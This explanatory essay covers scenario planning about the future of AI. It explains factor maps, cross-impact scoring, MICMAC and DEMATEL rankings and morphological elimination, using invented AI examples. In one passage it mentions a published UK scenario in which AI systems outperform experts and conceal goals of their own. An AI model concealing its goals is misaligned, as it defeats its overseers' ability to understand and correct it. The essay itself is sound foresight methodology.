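# Writing scenarios about the future of AI from maps of causal factors

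## Scenarios, factor maps and the step between them

Scenario planning prepares a government or firm for a future that nobody can predict well. Analysts describe several courses that events could take, and the organisation checks its plans against each. American defence analysts began the practice after the Second World War, the oil company Shell brought it into business around 1970, and in the past few years governments, think tanks and academics have applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Many of them first map the factors that could shape the future and how those factors influence one another, then write their stories. Foresight manuals cover the map at length but give much less guidance on how to get from it to a story.

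### Scenario and forecast

A scenario describes a course of events, or a future state, that its writer presents as possible, not as a prediction. A forecast is a claim about what will happen, or about how likely something is. In *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell*, Cornelius, Van de Putte and Romani (2005) write that a forecaster gives managers one answer, while a scenario planner gives them several quite different outlooks and keeps the uncertainty visible. They don't count two price forecasts under different assumptions, such as oil at 20 dollars and oil at 40, as scenarios, because a scenario also needs the sequence of events that leads to the price. Following Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario team, they argue that forecasts fail at major shifts, when a company most needs them, because forecasters assume that tomorrow will look much like today.

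AI is hard to forecast for similar reasons. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a report for the policy research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked. It notes that the median date AI researchers gave for machines that outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between a 2022 survey and the next one. Even a good forecast may be of little use to a planner, because a 20 percent chance of some event does not tell her whether anything she does would change it. The report recommends treating forecasts as raw material for scenarios, much as defence staffs prepare for a crisis over Taiwan without first agreeing on how likely it is.

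Foresight writers rely on the words "plausible", "probable" and "consistent", which readers easily confuse. A plausible scenario is one that can happen. Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi (2026) insist in *Polyscene*, a computer science paper on generating scenarios automatically, that all the scenarios in a set count as equally plausible, however probable each one is.

Adding detail to a story generally makes it less probable. If a storyline has ten steps, each with an 80 percent chance of happening given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8 to the tenth power, or about 11 percent, even though each step is likely. This is a serious problem if the storyline is read as a forecast, but not if it is read as a scenario, because the writer of a scenario doesn't claim that it is likely.

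A combination of developments is consistent when they do not work against one another, given the analyst's judgements about which influences which. A consistent scenario can still be very improbable, and its consistency means very little if those judgements are wrong.

### From RAND and Shell to AI

In the late 1940s Herman Kahn, a young defence analyst at RAND, began telling short stories about the ways hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. According to Art Kleiner's *The man who saw the future*, in strategy+business, the name "scenarios" came from Leo Rosten, one of the film people Kahn knew in California. By the mid-1960s Kahn was producing dozens of possible futures, often with mainframe computers. Kleiner thinks the method was so complex that it would have died out if two planners from Shell had not sought Kahn out.

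The two were Wack and his colleague Ted Newland. In 1967 they joined an exercise that Kahn ran at the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, looking ahead to the year 2000. The exercise produced a "standard" world of free trade and growth and a contrary world of protectionism and state control. Shell produced its first full set of scenarios in 1972. The six scenarios covered economic growth, oil supply and oil prices, and included a possible disruption of supply. Kleiner reports that the planners warned that oil could rise to as much as 10 dollars a barrel when it cost 2. After the Arab embargo of October 1973, the price reached 13 dollars by 1975, and the episode made the method well known.

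People disagree about how much credit the scenarios deserve. The historian Jenny Andersson, who worked through Shell's scenario archive for *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), thinks Wack and his disciple Peter Schwartz created much of the legend. In her reading, the planners also used scenarios to persuade managers and governments of a future in which the big oil companies still mattered. Even Cornelius and Romani, who worked for Shell as economists, list developments in their article that the scenario team underrated, including China's rise and the backlash against globalisation.

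In *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, Fosbrook (2017) traced the technique from thermonuclear defence projects to corporate planning offices and found that strategists combined rational and intuitive techniques that sometimes contradicted one another. The tension has lasted. In the 1980s Schwartz and Napier Collyns, both formerly of Shell, helped found the Global Business Network, which taught scenarios to the heads of multinationals. By 2002 Collyns was complaining that a method based on years of research had shrunk to a three- or four-day workshop.

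Computer scientists started using scenarios late. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, searched a decade of computing papers and found 59 that used scenarios to explore emerging technologies. About two a year appeared up to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. AI was the main subject of 21 of the 59.

Governments and international bodies have since published sets of scenarios. The United Kingdom's Government Office for Science wrote its first AI scenarios in 2023, released them in April 2025 and replaced them in June 2026. Its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes five, ranging from "Slow Burn", where progress slows and most harms stay contained, to "Take-Off", where AI systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks and conceal goals of their own. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), written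 for the OECD, has four scenarios, in which progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. The World Economic Forum's *Four Futures for Jobs in the New Economy* (2026) combines two factors, the advance of AI and the development of workers' talent, to produce four labour markets. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* presents five more futures. RAND also still works on scenarios. For *Infinite Potential*, its researchers ran 26 tabletop games between April 2025 and May 2026, in which former officials, executives and others worked through an invented AI crisis.

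### One storyline or a contrasting set

The published sets just named each consist of several short, deliberately different futures, but a scenario can also be one long, detailed story. Barnett and colleagues adopt a common typology from earlier scholars, which sorts scenarios by whether they address what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a chosen target. The sets mostly address what can happen, while the best-known single storylines about AI do not. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) aimed at predictive accuracy. Its follow-up, *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026), recommends a course in which the American and Chinese governments hold off superintelligence from 2030 until 2040.

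A single storyline has room for dates, decisions and reactions. It can show why one event led to another, and critics can dispute what it says happens in a particular month. However, RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, warns in its foresight guide that users take a lone scenario for a prediction. Readers given three scenarios tend to favor the middle one, and sets of more than four need a lot of explanation.

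A set of scenarios is useful for testing a plan, because it quickly reveals a policy that works in only one of five futures. The British office gives no likelihoods for its five scenarios and expects the real future to mix elements of them or to pass from one to another. Each narrative covers six topics in turn, describing the situation in 2030 with an occasional dated event, such as a market correction in 2028. The drawback is that readers learn a lot about 2030 but rather little about how the world got there.

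### The factor map

A factor is something that can change and affects how the future turns out. The British office calls its six factors "critical uncertainties", and other writers say variable, parameter or descriptor. A state is one of the values a factor can take. A factor map is a diagram or table of factors and the directed influences among them. The influences are called directed because A can influence B without B influencing A.

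Here is an invented map with four factors: the capability of AI systems, their adoption by firms and the public, investment in AI developers, and public trust. An analyst might draw five arrows.

| Influence | Effect of a rise in the first factor | Judgement behind the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Capability → adoption | Adoption rises | Better systems are useful for more tasks |
| Adoption → investment | Investment rises | Paying customers attract capital |
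| Investment → capability | Capability rises | Money buys computing power and researchers |
| Adoption → trust | Trust falls | More people run into the systems' mistakes |
| Trust → adoption | Adoption rises | People use what they trust |

A feedback loop is a chain of influences that returns to the factor it started from. The first three arrows form a reinforcing loop, in which more capability brings more adoption, which brings more investment and so still more capability. The loop reinforces falls as well as rises, so a drop in investment slows capability, then adoption, then investment again. The last two arrows form a dampening loop, in which wider use reduces trust and the loss of trust holds back wider use. A loop dampens change if a rise causes a fall along an odd number of its arrows, and reinforces change if that number is zero or even.

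Suppose each factor has two states. Capability is close to today's or far beyond it, adoption is narrow or broad, investment shrinks or grows, and trust is low or high. This gives 16 combinations, but not all of them are consistent. For example, capability far beyond today's and broad adoption with shrinking investment would conflict with two arrows, because broad adoption should attract investment and a lack of investment should hold capability back. It is harder to judge a combination of capability far beyond today's, broad adoption, growing investment and low trust. Capability increases adoption and distrust reduces it, so whether the combination is consistent depends on which effect is stronger, and arrows alone don't show that.

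### Drawing first or writing first

The main argument for drawing the map before writing is that it lets other people see the assumptions. The British office concedes that its scenarios generally assume that higher capability drives higher adoption, and that this could fail where access is limited or where legal and cultural barriers remain. That assumption is the first arrow in the table. A sceptic can point to it in a diagram and ask for the evidence, but may overlook it in twenty pages of narrative. A map also shows what the analyst left out. The British office deliberately excludes any intervention by the UK government so that departments can test policies against the scenarios.

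A map also makes people consider factors together. Convergence Analysis, a research group working on AI governance, gives an example with two factors: how soon artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most human work) arrives, and how hard it is to make it safe. Taking each factor alone, someone might prefer late arrival to early arrival and easy safety to hard safety. But if safety is easy, they might prefer early arrival because it brings the benefits sooner. RIVM adds that a diagram gives people from different fields a common language.

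Many writers still skip the map, and they have decent reasons. RIVM says that building one with a group of stakeholders takes substantial time and captures only what that group knows. Convergence Analysis looked at other researchers' attempt to chart 26 parameters bearing on existential risk from AI, each with its own sub-parameters. It judged the approach fragile because it takes a lot of up-front work that has to be right, and because a simple causal diagram probably misses much of a complex and unprecedented process. Shell's best-known work owed more to long study of particular people in particular positions, especially the pressures on the rulers of Iran and Saudi Arabia, than to any formal procedure Kleiner describes.

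Writing a scenario directly also forces the author to decide who does what and in which order, which a map leaves open. This may well be the better method for a small team that knows its subject deeply, but outsiders have a hard time telling which causal links the story depends on and which it could do without.

### The missing step

People who do draw the map run into a different difficulty. Helene Lavoix, who founded the Red Team Analysis Society and teaches strategic foresight, observes that many methods take the analyst as far as the main factors and then offer only an instruction like "flesh out the scenario and develop the story". She has her own technique for this step, which is a reason to discount her claim somewhat, but guides from public bodies support it. RIVM devotes pages of its guide to maps, rankings and axes, but admits that no single method exists for developing the scenarios.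 It lists 22 techniques, from regression analysis to catastrophe theory, and recommends none over the others. The British office describes each stage of its original selection. Five factors with two extremes each gave 32 combinations, which were narrowed to a shortlist of 13, and experts voted for the final five. About the writing itself, the office says only that the team drafted full narratives from expert input and its own assessment of plausible outcomes.

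The gap arises because "scenario" can mean either a combination of states or a course of events, and the more formal methods produce combinations. Abdelwahed and colleagues make this point about two long-established methods. Morphological analysis lists all the combinations of states and removes those that analysts judge impossible or unsuitable. Cross-impact balance (CIB) adds up scored influences between states to find combinations whose states support one another. Both methods produce a state of affairs that many different histories could lead to.

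Suppose the analyst accepts the combination of broad adoption and low trust in the four-factor map. People may have welcomed the systems at first, then lost trust as mistakes piled up, when firms could no longer do without them. Or the public may have distrusted AI from the start and employers imposed it anyway. The difference matters to a regulator, because only the first history includes some years of goodwill in which to act.

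A scenario can have a consistent end state and still be inconsistent along the way. Abdelwahed and colleagues illustrate this with a simplified oil crisis in which a united cartel imposes an embargo and later splits. Each event is possible when it happens, but a divided cartel cannot keep enforcing an embargo, so the story contradicts itself unless the embargo lapses. Catching the mistake requires checking every moment along the path.

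Turning a map into a story therefore takes several steps. The analyst fixes a question and an end date, draws the map, and cuts it down to the factors that matter most and are least certain, giving each a few possible states. The next step is to choose combinations of these states, by elimination or by cross-impact balance. A combination does not show how it came about, so the analyst then runs the influences forward through time to see in what order the factors could change. After that, the analyst adds a plot, meaning particular events that bring the changes about. Lavoix does this by working outward from one factor and its direct neighbours on the map, its "ego network". Finally, the analyst adds actors, the people, firms, states or AI systems whose aims and choices make the events happen.

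## Drawing the map and ranking its factors

Before listing factors, an analyst settles the question the map will answer and the period it will cover. Lavoix (2018) puts defining the question first, and in a guide to mapping Lavoix adds a time frame and a scope. With a question like "Will governments put binding limits on automated AI research by 2035?", the analyst can leave out any factor whose change would not affect the answer. "What will AI do to the world?" is too broad to exclude anything. What can change, and so what counts as a factor, also depends on the end date. The number of advanced chip factories is more or less fixed over the next two years, but over fifteen years it is a factor.

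### Turning headings into factors

In *Structural Analysis with the MICMAC Method & Actors' Strategy with MACTOR Method*, Arcade, Godet and colleagues advise a group to make its first list of factors as complete as it can, by brainstorming and by interviewing experts without a fixed set of questions. The group then merges, splits and drops factors until those left are comparable, normally no more than 80. It also writes a glossary that gives each factor's agreed definition, the problems it raises, its past trend and any break in that trend that people expect, hope for or fear. Arcade and colleagues expect the group to keep amending the glossary until the study ends, because its members come to understand each other by arguing over definitions.

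The first list of factors usually contains headings such as "geopolitics" or "AI safety". Geopolitics can't be high or low, so the analyst has to replace it with something that can, such as the intensity of rivalry between the American and Chinese governments over AI. She then names the factor's states, for instance low and high, and describes them well enough that two colleagues would classify the same situation in the same way. "A serious AI incident" needs a threshold, perhaps a billion dollars of damage, or the team will keep disagreeing about which incidents count.

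Factor names that contain a judgement make mistakes more likely later. Arcade and colleagues reprint a list of 65 factors for an African country, from a United Nations development project, and one of them is "Inadequacy of agricultural policies". A rise in that factor is a deterioration, so someone filling in plus and minus signs could easily get them backwards. "Quality of agricultural policies" would be safer.

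Lavoix assigns values to her variables only after reducing their number, so she doesn't have to define states for factors she later drops. The analyst still needs to know from the start which direction counts as a rise in each variable, because the sign of every link depends on it.

Some causal mappers think all this is too elaborate. Causal Map, a firm that makes causal-mapping software, rejects variables and deliberately doesn't record how strong a link is. It aims to code what people say about causes in ordinary language, and people mostly talk about one thing leading to another, without variables or scores. This seems right for interview transcripts, but a scenario writer needs states because she will later have to ask which ones can occur together.

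### Judging the links

The analyst next takes each pair of factors, A and B, and asks whether a rise in A would directly raise B, lower it or leave it unchanged, and how strong any effect would be. She can record the effect as a plus or minus sign with a score from 1 (weak) to 3 (strong), and leave the cell empty if she sees no direct influence.

A full map of n factors needs n(n − 1) judgements, because each factor could influence any of the others. Five factors need 20, nine need 72, and 25, the number of parameters behind the Centre for Future Generations' AI scenarios, need 600. Arcade and colleagues put the figure for 70 factors at almost 5,000 and allow a seminar of two or three days for the work. If one group answered every question in three eight-hour days, it would have about 18 seconds for each. They defend asking every question because it raises some that nobody would otherwise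 have asked. That is surely true, but at that speed people can record little more than a first impression.

There is no good way to avoid asking about each pair of factors. Settanni, Heijungs and Srai (2022), in *Where have all the equations gone?*, contrast influence with a relation such as age. If A is twice as old as C, and C is half as old as B, then A and B are the same age and nobody needs to ask about them. Influence doesn't allow this kind of inference. An analyst who knows only that rivalry speeds up research and that research causes incidents can't infer whether rivalry also causes incidents directly.

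Most cells should end up empty. Arcade and colleagues find that a satisfactory table is about 20 percent full, which would mean some 120 arrows for 25 factors. They warn against three mistakes that fill it up:

- The group enters influences in both directions when one of them is much more direct than the other.
- It draws an arrow from A to B when the influence really passes through another factor on the list.
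- It mistakes two factors that move together for cause and effect, when a third factor drives them both.

An empty cell is a judgement too, and critics of a finished map rarely look at the arrows that nobody drew.

### Whose beliefs the map records

The political scientist Robert Axelrod developed this kind of diagram in the 1970s to study how politicians think. His coders broke documents into simple assertions, each with a cause, an effect, and a positive, negative or neutral link between them. Joined together, the assertions formed what he called a cognitive map. The coders could add up the effects of each policy along the arrows and see whether the politician had chosen one that was good according to his own beliefs. One of the cases was a British committee debating Middle East policy in 1918. Gruetzemacher and Paradice (2019), in *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (human-level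 AI), trace the term "cognitive map" to the psychologist Edward Tolman, who used it in 1948 when writing about rats.

A cognitive map therefore describes a belief, which may be wrong. As Causal Map points out, most people who draw such maps know that modelling what somebody thinks about causes differs from modelling the causes. Yet foresight teams often collect experts' opinions, draw them as arrows, and later discuss the diagram as though it showed the actual causes, without noticing the shift. In one encouraging case from Axelrod's book, experts mapped a possible crisis in Jordan before Syria intervened there in 1970, and their map of the real crisis closely resembled the earlier one. But since experts drew both maps, the resemblance may partly reflect their habits of thought.

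Scenario planners use the same diagrams, usually called causal maps, to get people from different organisations to compare their beliefs. Goodier, Austin and colleagues (2010), in *Causal mapping and scenario building with multiple organisations*, ran 13 workshops for the British construction industry, in which participants from many organisations built simple scenarios in two to four hours. In one exercise, the others looked at a participant's own causal map and reacted to it. The researchers found that people engaged with the future and saw better how issues are connected. Their evidence is feedback and observation, so it supports the claim that mapping is a good way to get people talking, but it doesn't show whether the resulting scenarios were any good. Because the maps contain a great many issues, Soetanto, Dainty and colleagues (2011) offered a method for analysing them in a follow-up,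 *Unravelling the complexity of collective mental models*.

The main attempt to map the technical route to human-level AI went less well. Gruetzemacher and Paradice describe a 2009 workshop where 13 experts, all already working on human-level AI, tried to agree on a roadmap. Participants tended to favour routes that matched their own research, and the group ended up with a grid of milestones. The two argue that a directed graph would show several rival routes at once, so nobody would have to agree on one. They also mention fuzzy cognitive maps, a later version that a computer can run.

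### A published map of speed and safety

*Why AI Governance Keeps Prioritising Speed Over Safety* (Reddy, 2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, uses a small causal map to examine why governments find it so hard to return to safety after choosing industrial policy. At the centre of the map is "creative insecurity", the political scientist Mark Taylor's term for the external threat that makes domestic rivals unite behind national technology.

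The map has two reinforcing loops. In the "Build Race", insecurity leads to industrial policy, industrial policy attracts investment, investment raises capability, and one side's greater capability makes the other side insecure. In the "Sinking Floor", insecurity makes states less willing to accept binding commitments, so agreements get weaker and the regime loses credibility. Insecurity then stays high because states don't trust the rules to protect them. This loop has two negative arrows, since insecurity reduces willingness and credibility reduces insecurity, and an even number of negative arrows makes a loop reinforcing.

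The third loop, the "Lagging Brake", is dampening. Visible harm leads the public to demand oversight, and regulation follows. Reddy thinks the loop acts too late because harms surface slowly. He also thinks it is too weak, because lobbying grows with investment and capable models spread to thousands of firms that are hard to regulate. Better monitoring could strengthen it, in his view, and so could a shocking event that shortens the delay. His example is Anthropic's Mythos model, whose ability to exploit software flaws on its own prompted governments to consider oversight before release.

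Reddy's arrow from insecurity to unwillingness is open to doubt, since frightened states have sometimes signed agreements. He also doesn't say how strong the arrows are, so we can't tell from his map alone whether the brake could ever overcome the two races. His explanation depends heavily on a delay, which an analyst who records only signs and scores would miss. Reddy says he used the language model Claude to brainstorm the diagram.

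### The five-factor example

The next map is invented, and so are all its numbers. It has five factors, each with two states:

- Automated AI research (R) is the share of the work of building new AI systems that AI systems do with little human direction. It is low or high.
- State rivalry (V) over AI is low or high.
- A binding safety agreement (T) between the leading states is absent or in force.
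- A serious AI incident (I) has not happened or has happened.
- Public opposition (O) to advanced AI is low or high.

For T and I, a "rise" means a move towards an agreement in force or towards an incident.

The analyst draws eight arrows. Automated research increases rivalry (R→V +2), because a lead that can grow quickly frightens the side that is behind. It also makes incidents more likely (R→I +2), because people supervise less of the work. Rivalry strongly speeds up the automation of research (V→R +3) and makes an agreement harder to reach (V→T −2). An agreement restrains automated research (T→R −2) and prevents a few incidents (T→I −1). An incident strongly increases public opposition (I→O +3), which puts strong pressure on governments to agree (O→T +3).

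In the table, each row shows how a factor affects the others, and each column shows how the others affect that factor. The row and column sums leave out the signs.

| From ↓ to → | R | V | T | I | O | Influence (row sum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R, automated AI research | | +2 | | +2 | | 4 |
| V, state rivalry | +3 | | −2 | | | 5 |
| T, binding safety agreement | −2 | | | −1 | | 3 |
| I, serious AI incident | | | | | +3 | 3 |
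| O, public opposition | | | +3 | | | 3 |
| Dependence (column sum) | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 18 |

The map contains four feedback loops. In one, research and rivalry reinforce each other directly (R→V→R). In another, they do so through the agreement (R→V→T→R). More research increases rivalry, rivalry makes an agreement less likely, and without an agreement research speeds up. This loop is reinforcing because its two negative arrows cancel out.

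The other two loops are dampening, with one negative arrow each. In the first, more automated research makes an incident more likely, an incident increases opposition, opposition brings an agreement, and the agreement restrains research (R→I→O→T→R). The second leaves out research (T→I→O→T). An agreement prevents incidents, fewer incidents reduce opposition, and less opposition puts governments under less pressure to keep the agreement. A safety treaty that works can therefore lose public support, a possibility that a team that went straight to writing might never have considered.

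### Influence and dependence

The sums give a first ranking. A factor's influence is its row sum, the total strength with which it acts on the others, and its dependence is its column sum. Rivalry has the highest influence, with 5, and the lowest dependence, with 2. Research is second in influence with 4, and the agreement, the incident and public opposition tie at 3.

Arcade and colleagues plot every factor on a chart with dependence along the bottom and influence up the side, and divide it into four parts:

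- Determinant factors have high influence and low dependence, and much of the system follows from them.
- Relay factors are high on both. They are unstable, because any change in them spreads and may come back to them.
- Result factors have low influence and high dependence.
- Autonomous factors are low on both, and analysts often drop them.

The average here is 3.6, so rivalry is a determinant, research is a relay, the agreement is a result, and the incident and public opposition are autonomous. Dropping the autonomous factors at this stage would delete both dampening loops, leaving a story in which research and rivalry push each other upwards and nothing stops them.

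Arcade and colleagues also look at the overall pattern of the points. If they lie close to the two axes, in an L shape, a few determinants drive many results and the system's response is fairly predictable. If they spread along the diagonal, many factors are both cause and effect, and the response is much harder to predict.

### Indirect influence and MICMAC

A factor that directly affects few others can still matter a lot if those few are influential. In the early 1970s Michel Godet and J. C. Duperrin developed a way to count this indirect influence for a study of nuclear energy in France. They called it MICMAC, a French acronym for a cross-impact matrix that the analyst multiplies to rank the factors. Despite the name, it has little to do with cross-impact balance, which looks for self-supporting combinations of states.

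The analyst takes the table without its signs and multiplies it by itself. Each cell of the new table adds up the two-step routes from one factor to another, and each route counts as the product of its two strengths. The row sums are easy to work out by hand. For each arrow that leaves a factor, multiply its strength by the direct influence of the factor it points to, and add the results:

- Rivalry has an arrow of 3 to research, whose influence is 4, and an arrow of 2 to the agreement, whose influence is 3. That gives 3 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 18.
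- Research gets 2 × 5 + 2 × 3 = 16.
- The agreement gets 2 × 4 + 1 × 3 = 11.
- The incident gets 3 × 3 = 9.
- Public opposition gets 3 × 3 = 9.

| Factor | Direct influence | Direct dependence | Two-step influence | Two-step dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V | 5 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| R | 4 | 5 | 16 | 16 |
| T | 3 | 5 | 11 | 13 |
| I | 3 | 3 | 9 | 15 |
| O | 3 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The agreement now ranks ahead of the incident and public opposition, with which it was tied, because it acts on research, which acts strongly on the rest. The incident's dependence has changed even more. It looked rather isolated in the direct count, but at two steps only research depends more on the other factors.

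Multiplying again adds up the three-step routes and separates the last two factors, with V at 70, R at 54, T at 41, O at 33 and I at 27. Further multiplications don't change this order. According to Arcade and colleagues, rankings generally settle once routes are four or five steps long, and the MICMAC software never goes beyond the ninth power.

In the African study, the country's capacity for economic management ranked first for influence whether or not indirect routes were counted. When they were counted, the quality of state intervention rose from eighth to second, and the freedom of civil society to express itself rose from thirteenth to fifth. The inadequacy of agricultural policies fell from sixth to seventeenth. The other nine factors in the top ten stayed there.

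Arcade and colleagues say this is typical. They estimate that about 80 percent of the results confirm what the group already thought, and say the useful part is the other 20 percent, which surprises people and makes them look again. They regard the 80 percent as a partial validation of the method, but it is very weak evidence, because results calculated from the group's own scores ought to resemble its opinions.

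### What critics object to

Settanni and colleagues make the most careful case against MICMAC. Its inventors assume without proof that the ranking becomes stable after enough multiplications, but it doesn't always. If a map has no loops, every route comes to an end, and after a few multiplications the table contains only zeros. The ranking may not become stable on a map with loops either. Suppose the five-factor map were reduced to research and rivalry, with the same two arrows between them. Rivalry leads by 3 to 2 in the direct count, the two tie at 6 after one multiplication, and rivalry leads by 18 to 12 after the next. The ranking keeps alternating between a tie and a lead for rivalry, however many times the table is multiplied.

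A theorem about matrices, due to Perron and Frobenius, gives conditions under which this can't happen. If every factor can reach every other along the arrows, and no whole number greater than 1 divides the lengths of all the loops, each factor's share of the total settles to a fixed value. The five-factor map meets both conditions, the second because it has a loop of two steps and a loop of three. The method is therefore still usable, but each map should be checked first, which takes a computer almost no time. Settanni and colleagues complain that hardly anyone does this check.

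The scores are a bigger problem, because multiplying them makes sense only if "strong" is three times as much as "weak", and nobody has established that. Suppose the analyst keeps every judgement but scores "strong" as 4 instead of 3. Rivalry and research still come first and second. But third place goes to the incident after one multiplication, the agreement after two and public opposition after three, and then the cycle repeats, because with these scores the three factors are approaching an exact tie. A planner could rely on the top two places in this example, but not on the order of the rest.

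Arcade and colleagues reply that the pattern of links matters much more than their exact strength, so extra precision is rarely worth the effort in a complex network. The example partly supports this. If the analyst replaces every score with a 1, the ranking from the third power on is V, R, T, O, I, the same as with scores of 1 to 3. Comparing several scoring schemes takes little work and shows which places in a ranking depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers.

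Multiplying also makes long routes count for more than short ones. Two arrows of 3 in a row produce 9, while the strongest possible direct influence is 3, although one would expect influence to weaken as it passes from factor to factor. DEMATEL, a rival method from the same period, avoids this. The analyst divides all the scores by the largest row sum, which is 5 here, and then adds up routes of every length, so a strong arrow counts as 0.6 and two in a row as 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The total influence in the example is 3.6 for rivalry, 2.9 for research, 2.1 for the agreement, 1.9 for public opposition and 1.7 for the incident. The order is the same as in the higher powers of MICMAC, but the reasoning is easier to defend.

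MICMAC users also discard the signs of the influences. Automated research makes an agreement less likely through rivalry (2 × −2 = −4) and more likely through incidents and public opposition (2 × 3 × 3 = +18). MICMAC users count both as influence, so they can't tell whether research makes an agreement more or less likely. Arcade and colleagues know that simulations can include signs and delays, but they doubt the value of such models because the data are hard to get, the assumptions become unmanageable beyond about 20 factors, and a simulation shows how changes spread through a network without showing how the network itself might change. These are fair objections to simulating a map of 70 factors, but they don't justify leaving the signs off a map of ten, since the analyst has to think about the direction of each influence anyway.

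Many published studies that mention MICMAC skip its matrix multiplication. Settanni and colleagues examined 50 studies of supply-chain risk that used this family of methods and found only one that referred correctly to the original procedure. Many of the others used the name for the four-part chart alone. The sample covers one field and was not meant to be exhaustive, but a reader who sees "a MICMAC analysis" in a report on AI should check what the team calculated.

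### When analysts disagree

Two competent people can fill in the same table differently, and the disagreements that matter most are about signs. Suppose a colleague thinks rivalry makes an agreement more likely, because the United States and the Soviet Union signed arms control treaties as rivals. She changes V→T from −2 to +2. The MICMAC ranking stays the same because it leaves out signs, so a team that looked only at the ranking would miss this disagreement. But the loop R→V→T→R has changed from reinforcing to dampening, which leaves the map with only one reinforcing loop.

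Averaging makes this worse. The average of −2 and +2 is 0, so the team's map would have no arrow between rivalry and the agreement, even though both analysts think there is a link. Settanni and colleagues found that studies which collected answers individually nearly always averaged them. Studies that report a single answer from the whole group seldom explain how the group reached it, and only two of the 50 said that the experts had voted.

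Arcade and colleagues prefer discussion in a group of no more than 12 people from as many fields as possible. They admit that one dominant field can bias the result and that a group can agree on a mistake. Coders of policy documents use a stricter routine, in which two groups code the same texts separately, each settles its own internal differences, and the two compare results only at the end. A foresight team could do the same with its table and mark the cells where the groups differ. If the groups still disagree about a sign after discussing it, it is probably better to keep two maps and write scenarios from both, because the team has found something it doesn't know about the future.

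### Where the map ends

Every map leaves factors out, and these omissions can determine the scenario. If the analyst had considered public opposition outside her subject, she would have dropped O and its two arrows. The incident would then affect nothing, and only the two reinforcing loops would remain. An expert in military strategy might well draw that map in good faith and, because he left out public opposition, conclude that the race can't slow down.

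Workshops have a related difficulty with actors, because people name the players they already regard as important or threatening. Lavoix (2014), in an article on the crisis in Ukraine, describes the challenge of bringing the relevant actors into a map as objectively as possible. One defence is to ask what else could change each factor on the map, and to add any answer that comes up more than once. In the five-factor example, this would soon add the supply of advanced chips, which affects research, and elections, which affect how far governments respond to public opposition.

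The analyst could keep asking the same question forever, so they also have to cut factors. In *Revisiting influence analysis*, Lavoix gives practical reasons for this: people can combine only a few variables in their heads, time is short, and clients dislike complicated models. She warns that careless cutting can bring back the biases the map was supposed to remove, or make the map too simple to be useful. She wants the reduced map to stay faithful to the full one and remain a dynamic network, because she argues that a static model can hardly produce a sketch of the future. She teaches this ranking step with the network program Gephi.

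Arcade and colleagues also suggest shortening the list by merging factors that form a loop into one larger factor. This works when a big map has several separate loops. In the five-factor example, every factor can reach every other, so merging would leave a single factor, "the AI race", which is not enough to build a scenario from. Arcade and colleagues accept that the technique is of little use for a system this interconnected.

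A ranking by influence also doesn't measure uncertainty, and scenario writers need factors that are both important and uncertain. Arcade and colleagues therefore divide the most influential factors into two groups. If a factor follows a trend that no actor can do much about, they extend the trend. If it depends on what actors decide, they give it several possible outcomes and explore the combinations. Rivalry ranks first in the example, but if everyone on the team expects it to stay high until 2035, it should be high in every scenario.

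## Choosing combinations of outcomes by elimination

Once an analyst has cut the map down to a few factors and chosen the possible states of each, she has to decide which combinations of states to write about. There are usually far too many to cover them all. Nine factors with two states each have 512 combinations, and 25 such factors have more than 33 million. Some teams avoid the problem by using only two factors. Others list every combination and strike out the ones they don't want until few enough remain for people to read.

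### The two-axis matrix

To build a two-axis matrix, the analyst picks the two factors she considers most important and uncertain, draws them as crossing axes, and writes one scenario for each quarter. The World Economic Forum's four labour-market scenarios fit this pattern. If the axes are the capability of AI systems and cooperation between states, one quarter has very capable systems and a working agreement between states, and the opposite quarter has modest systems and little cooperation. A group can sketch the four scenarios in an afternoon, and a busy minister can remember them.

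The axes leave every other factor undecided. If the minister also wants to know whether powerful AI models will be free to download, the writer has to decide that separately for each quarter of the grid, usually by intuition, and readers may think the answer followed from the axes.

The axes should also be independent, as the Government Office for Science advises in the glossary to its AI scenarios. The office assumes that higher capability generally drives higher adoption. If it used those two factors as its axes, two of the four scenarios would be wasted, because few people would believe in high capability with low adoption or low capability with high adoption.

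### Listing every combination and checking pairs

Morphological analysis can handle more factors. The analyst makes a table with one column for each factor, lists the factor's states beneath it, and forms a combination by taking one state from each column. A factor's states mustn't overlap, or the same future could belong to two combinations, and they must cover every possibility, or some futures would belong to none. Boettcher (2025), in *Foresight to Navigate Climate Policy Futures*, makes this a rule for uncertainties about climate policy and calls for at least three states for each.

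She then looks for pairs of states that contradict each other. Practitioners call this a cross-consistency assessment. It saves much work, because a contradiction between two states rules out every combination that contains both. Nine factors with two states each form 36 pairs, and each pair of factors has four pairs of states, so 144 judgements cover all 512 combinations. For 25 such factors, 1,200 judgements would cover the 33 million combinations.

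The invented map of capability, adoption, investment and trust from the first section has 16 combinations. Suppose the analyst decides that investment can't shrink if adoption is broad or if capability is far beyond today's. Each of these two rules eliminates four combinations, but they have two in common, so ten remain. Investment shrinks in only two of the ten. Both have narrow adoption and capability close to today's, and they differ only in whether the public trusts AI.

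Once an analyst strikes out a pair of states, no scenario can contain both. If she strikes out widespread use of AI combined with falling investment, for example, no scenario can show investors deserting a technology that everyone uses, which sometimes happens, perhaps because nobody makes money from it. She should therefore record whether she struck out each pair because the states contradict each other by definition, because she thinks they are unlikely to occur together, or because her client doesn't care about the combination. A reader can check the first reason without knowing anything about AI, but the other two are matters of opinion.

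### Nine yes-or-no questions about AI

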